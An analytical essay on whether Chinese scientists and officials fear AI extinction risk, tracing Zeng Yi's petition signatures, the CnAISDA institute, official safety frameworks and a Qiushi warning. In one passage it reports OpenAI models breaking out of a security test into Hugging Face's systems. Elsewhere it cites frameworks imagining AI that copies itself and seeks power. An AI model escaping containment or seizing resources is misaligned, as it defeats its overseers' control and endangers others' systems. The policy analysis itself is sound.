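Zeng's worry is hard to dispute, even though signing a foreign petition can bring a scientist invitations to foreign meetings. He has repeated the warning for three years, in Beijing as well as abroad. He signed statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. On 29 April 2026 he joined a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders and, according to MIRI, said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

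In July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that AI might cause human extinction because people had found no way to stop it from exploiting their weaknesses, the near-term argument he had made to the Security Council. 观察者网 reported that he also said nobody would ever build an AI that was mathematically certain to be safe, and concluded that people should never let AI make decisions for them.

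Zeng ran a safety institute by then, so the warning did him little harm and may have helped him. His work on the 2019 Beijing AI Principles is better evidence that he means it, because he was already discussing superintelligence before he ran such an institute.

Other senior figures have put it more strongly. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, quotes him. It also notes that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, had signed two of the Dialogues' three statements by then.

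Neither Yao nor Xue is among the nine mainland-linked names on the October 2024 copy of the extinction statement. Nine is very few, but the list is a poor count of China's worried scientists because it lacks two of the most prominent. The true number is certainly higher, though no one knows by how much.

### Whether the concern was spreading

In October 2023 Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise run by the signatory Brian Tse, published a report on AI safety in China. It described frontier AI risk as a common topic of debate among Chinese experts that year. As evidence, it cited the Chinese signatures on both documents and discussions at two large Beijing conferences, the Zhongguancun Forum and the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. According to the report, only a few leading experts voiced such worries in 2016, and the language model GPT-3 prompted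 more discussion in 2020, but not enough for a dedicated session at the main AI conferences.

The signatures add little to this argument about a trend, because the organisers launched the two documents within ten weeks of each other. The conference evidence is better but not independent. Concordia AI was partly measuring the results of its own work, since it co-hosted the academy's full-day forum on AI safety, where Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman were among the speakers.

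Some of the evidence was independent of Concordia AI. On 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement, Baidu's chief executive Robin Li called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to mention the subject in public. Most of his speech was about the benefits of large models, and he also wanted China to take part in writing international rules. Still, in March one of his executives had told Chinese companies to think less and act sooner.

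Chinese researchers also published more on AI safety. Concordia AI counted at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories that had released preprints on the subject in the year before its report. Singer and colleagues describe a similar rise and give the example of SALAD-Bench, which tests, among other things, whether a language model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a domestic set of safety commitments.

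This does not mean developers wanted to slow down. Only a third of respondents to the survey by Zeng's team had supported any pause. In November 2026, jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considered self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression was that Chinese companies had come to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If that is right, it would explain how safety research could grow quickly in China while support for a pause did not.

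### From the signatures to CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues make the most specific claim about what the signatures achieved. They argue that senior Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China by signing the extinction statement and joining the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, though economic growth remained the higher priority.

At the summit, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of well-connected Chinese experts then wanted a counterpart. This led to CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, probably by mistake, because Carnegie published the study MIRI cites that month.

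Zeng had some part in this. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September a slide in his speech at the United Nations mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The latter name is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later, so he very likely knew about the plan early and may have helped to shape it.

Singer and colleagues profile four people involved in building CnAISDA: Zeng, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Only Zeng is on the October 2024 copy of the extinction statement. The other three had joined the international discussion by other routes, through the Dialogues or diplomacy. Singer and colleagues also write far more about Bletchley and the foreign institutes than about the statement, and they quote no Chinese official who mentions the signatures. The statement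 may have made the subject more respectable, but China would have encountered it at Bletchley anyway.

Max Tegmark, whose organisation published the pause letter, provides a more personal link to it. In Singer and colleagues' account, the first public sign of a Chinese institute came at the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists were receptive to the idea in response to Tegmark's comments. His contacts in China could easily have mattered more than the petition.

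CnAISDA is also weak evidence that the government is afraid. Fu says it has government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the state. They found no sign of separate staff or a budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

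Even so, in the document it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint, CnAISDA asks for thresholds that would give early warning when an AI system could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence. That is much closer to the extinction statement than anything the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed in 2023.

Sceptics also point out that scientists like Zeng advise but do not make decisions. Concordia AI counts him as one of seven experts on the science ministry's AI governance committee. Singer and colleagues reply that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. They think this group may have had some influence, but describe its views as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

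### Whether the state shares the fear

Chinese officials called for keeping AI under human control in the ethical norms of 2021, before either Western document existed. Readers can easily read too much into such language, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When officials required safety assessments of generative AI in 2023, they were mainly concerned with politically sensitive output.

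Later texts are more explicit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the first official loss-of-control scenario to September 2024. Drafters working under the Cyberspace Administration did not rule out, in a safety framework, that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the new version to threats to human survival.

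Regulators then began to apply the idea. Under May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. In July Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control. A third version of the safety framework followed in September and again included loss of control, according to Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, in an interview with 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*.

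The sceptical reading is that Chinese policymakers are preparing for a problem they expect to manage. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes them as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. This fits the frameworks well, since a government can plan for loss of control without thinking it likely. Zeng, by contrast, says that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. An official who agreed with him would have trouble explaining why China should keep building more capable models.

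Catherine Thorbecke goes further in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She argues that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. An essay that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published on 13 September 2026 supports her, because its fears are about what people, including foreigners, might do with AI. Chen presented AI as an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). He also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

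Thorbecke adds that China had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering", but official remarks that week were more ambiguous. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained that spreading threat narratives disrupted AI governance. 华侨网, an overseas Chinese news site, reported that he was responding to Elon Musk and others who had mentioned China when they called for a slowdown, so he may well have meant stories about a Chinese threat. The *Global Times*, which had printed Zeng's essay in 2023, was less ambiguous, attacking Anthropic's call to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in *The Straits Times*.

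### The warning in *Qiushi*

The best evidence against the sceptics appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people had not intended and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

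The passage is a single sentence in a long article, and it follows mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress. Others may see the warning as the journal's view and not a change of policy. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development, and wants governments to leave industry room to experiment. But the editors evidently didn't consider the sentence a mistake, because the journal's website ran it again on 27 November in a shorter version of the article that left out the policy proposals.

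Qing Yuan mentions neither Zeng nor the 2023 documents. A July commentary on the same website suggests a more immediate cause. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) responds to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong cites Hinton and Musk on the danger, gives Yann LeCun's opposing view, and names no Chinese scientist. Zhong concludes that loss of control is a real risk but that refusing to develop AI is the wrong response.

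Zeng or Yao may have influenced such articles through private advice, but on the public evidence, the *Qiushi* warning followed the signatures and did not result from them. The panel with Sanders and the statements at the Dialogues also came later. They show that Zeng remained active, but not that either petition led to them. Singer and colleagues trace only CnAISDA to the extinction statement, which they describe as one influence among several.

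### Whether China would cooperate

MIRI lists Zeng's two signatures among promising signals from China, alongside statements by Xi and other leaders, and presents them all as evidence of a desire to coordinate on AI. But MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, so the list cannot show how common they are.

Some excerpts also omit the conditions. MIRI quotes Xi's July call for early warning and emergency response systems, but not the next sentence, in which he urged countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, a *People's Daily* article by Chen Zhimin (2026), includes that sentence, which is very likely aimed at the United States, whose restrictions on technology exports China resents. MIRI also quotes Ambassador Zhang Jun's 2023 remark about a stop button, but not his complaint in the same speech about a "certain developed country"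 that sought technological hegemony. Concordia AI reported that complaint.

Concordia AI was more cautious at the time. It took the ambassador's words as a sign that the government knew of extreme risks, but wrote that it remained to be seen whether China, or any government, would be willing to act on them.

China has since become more willing to build institutions, preferably ones in which it has a large say. It works through the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body set up in Shanghai in 2026. Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust while broader agreement is out of reach. Miailhe wants China and the United States to start with the harder task of agreeing on limits for loss of control and malicious use. The first step would be a system for monitoring and responding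 to incidents. If Beijing follows Qing Yuan's order, cooperation could grow for years without addressing the risk that Zeng signed a warning about.

American critics doubt that China would restrain itself. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the *Australian Financial Review* in April 2023 that he opposed the six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. President Trump made a similar argument in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he worried about losing America's edge and thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

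Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety concerns have too small an effect on the race to matter, and might even help America. This is more convincing for safety tests than for a pause, which is meant to slow the leader down. A better reply to Schmidt is that the pause would have lasted only six months, and Zhou Hongyi thought Chinese companies were two years behind. That reply gets weaker as the gap narrows or the pause gets longer.

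Miailhe largely accepts the critics' premise. He thinks that the race has to slow down, but that other countries will have little reason to hold back if either power refuses. Zeng's signature does not help much, since he could not commit Baidu or the Chinese government to anything.

Governments can make such commitments, and in November 2026 the US and China took a small step toward them. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.
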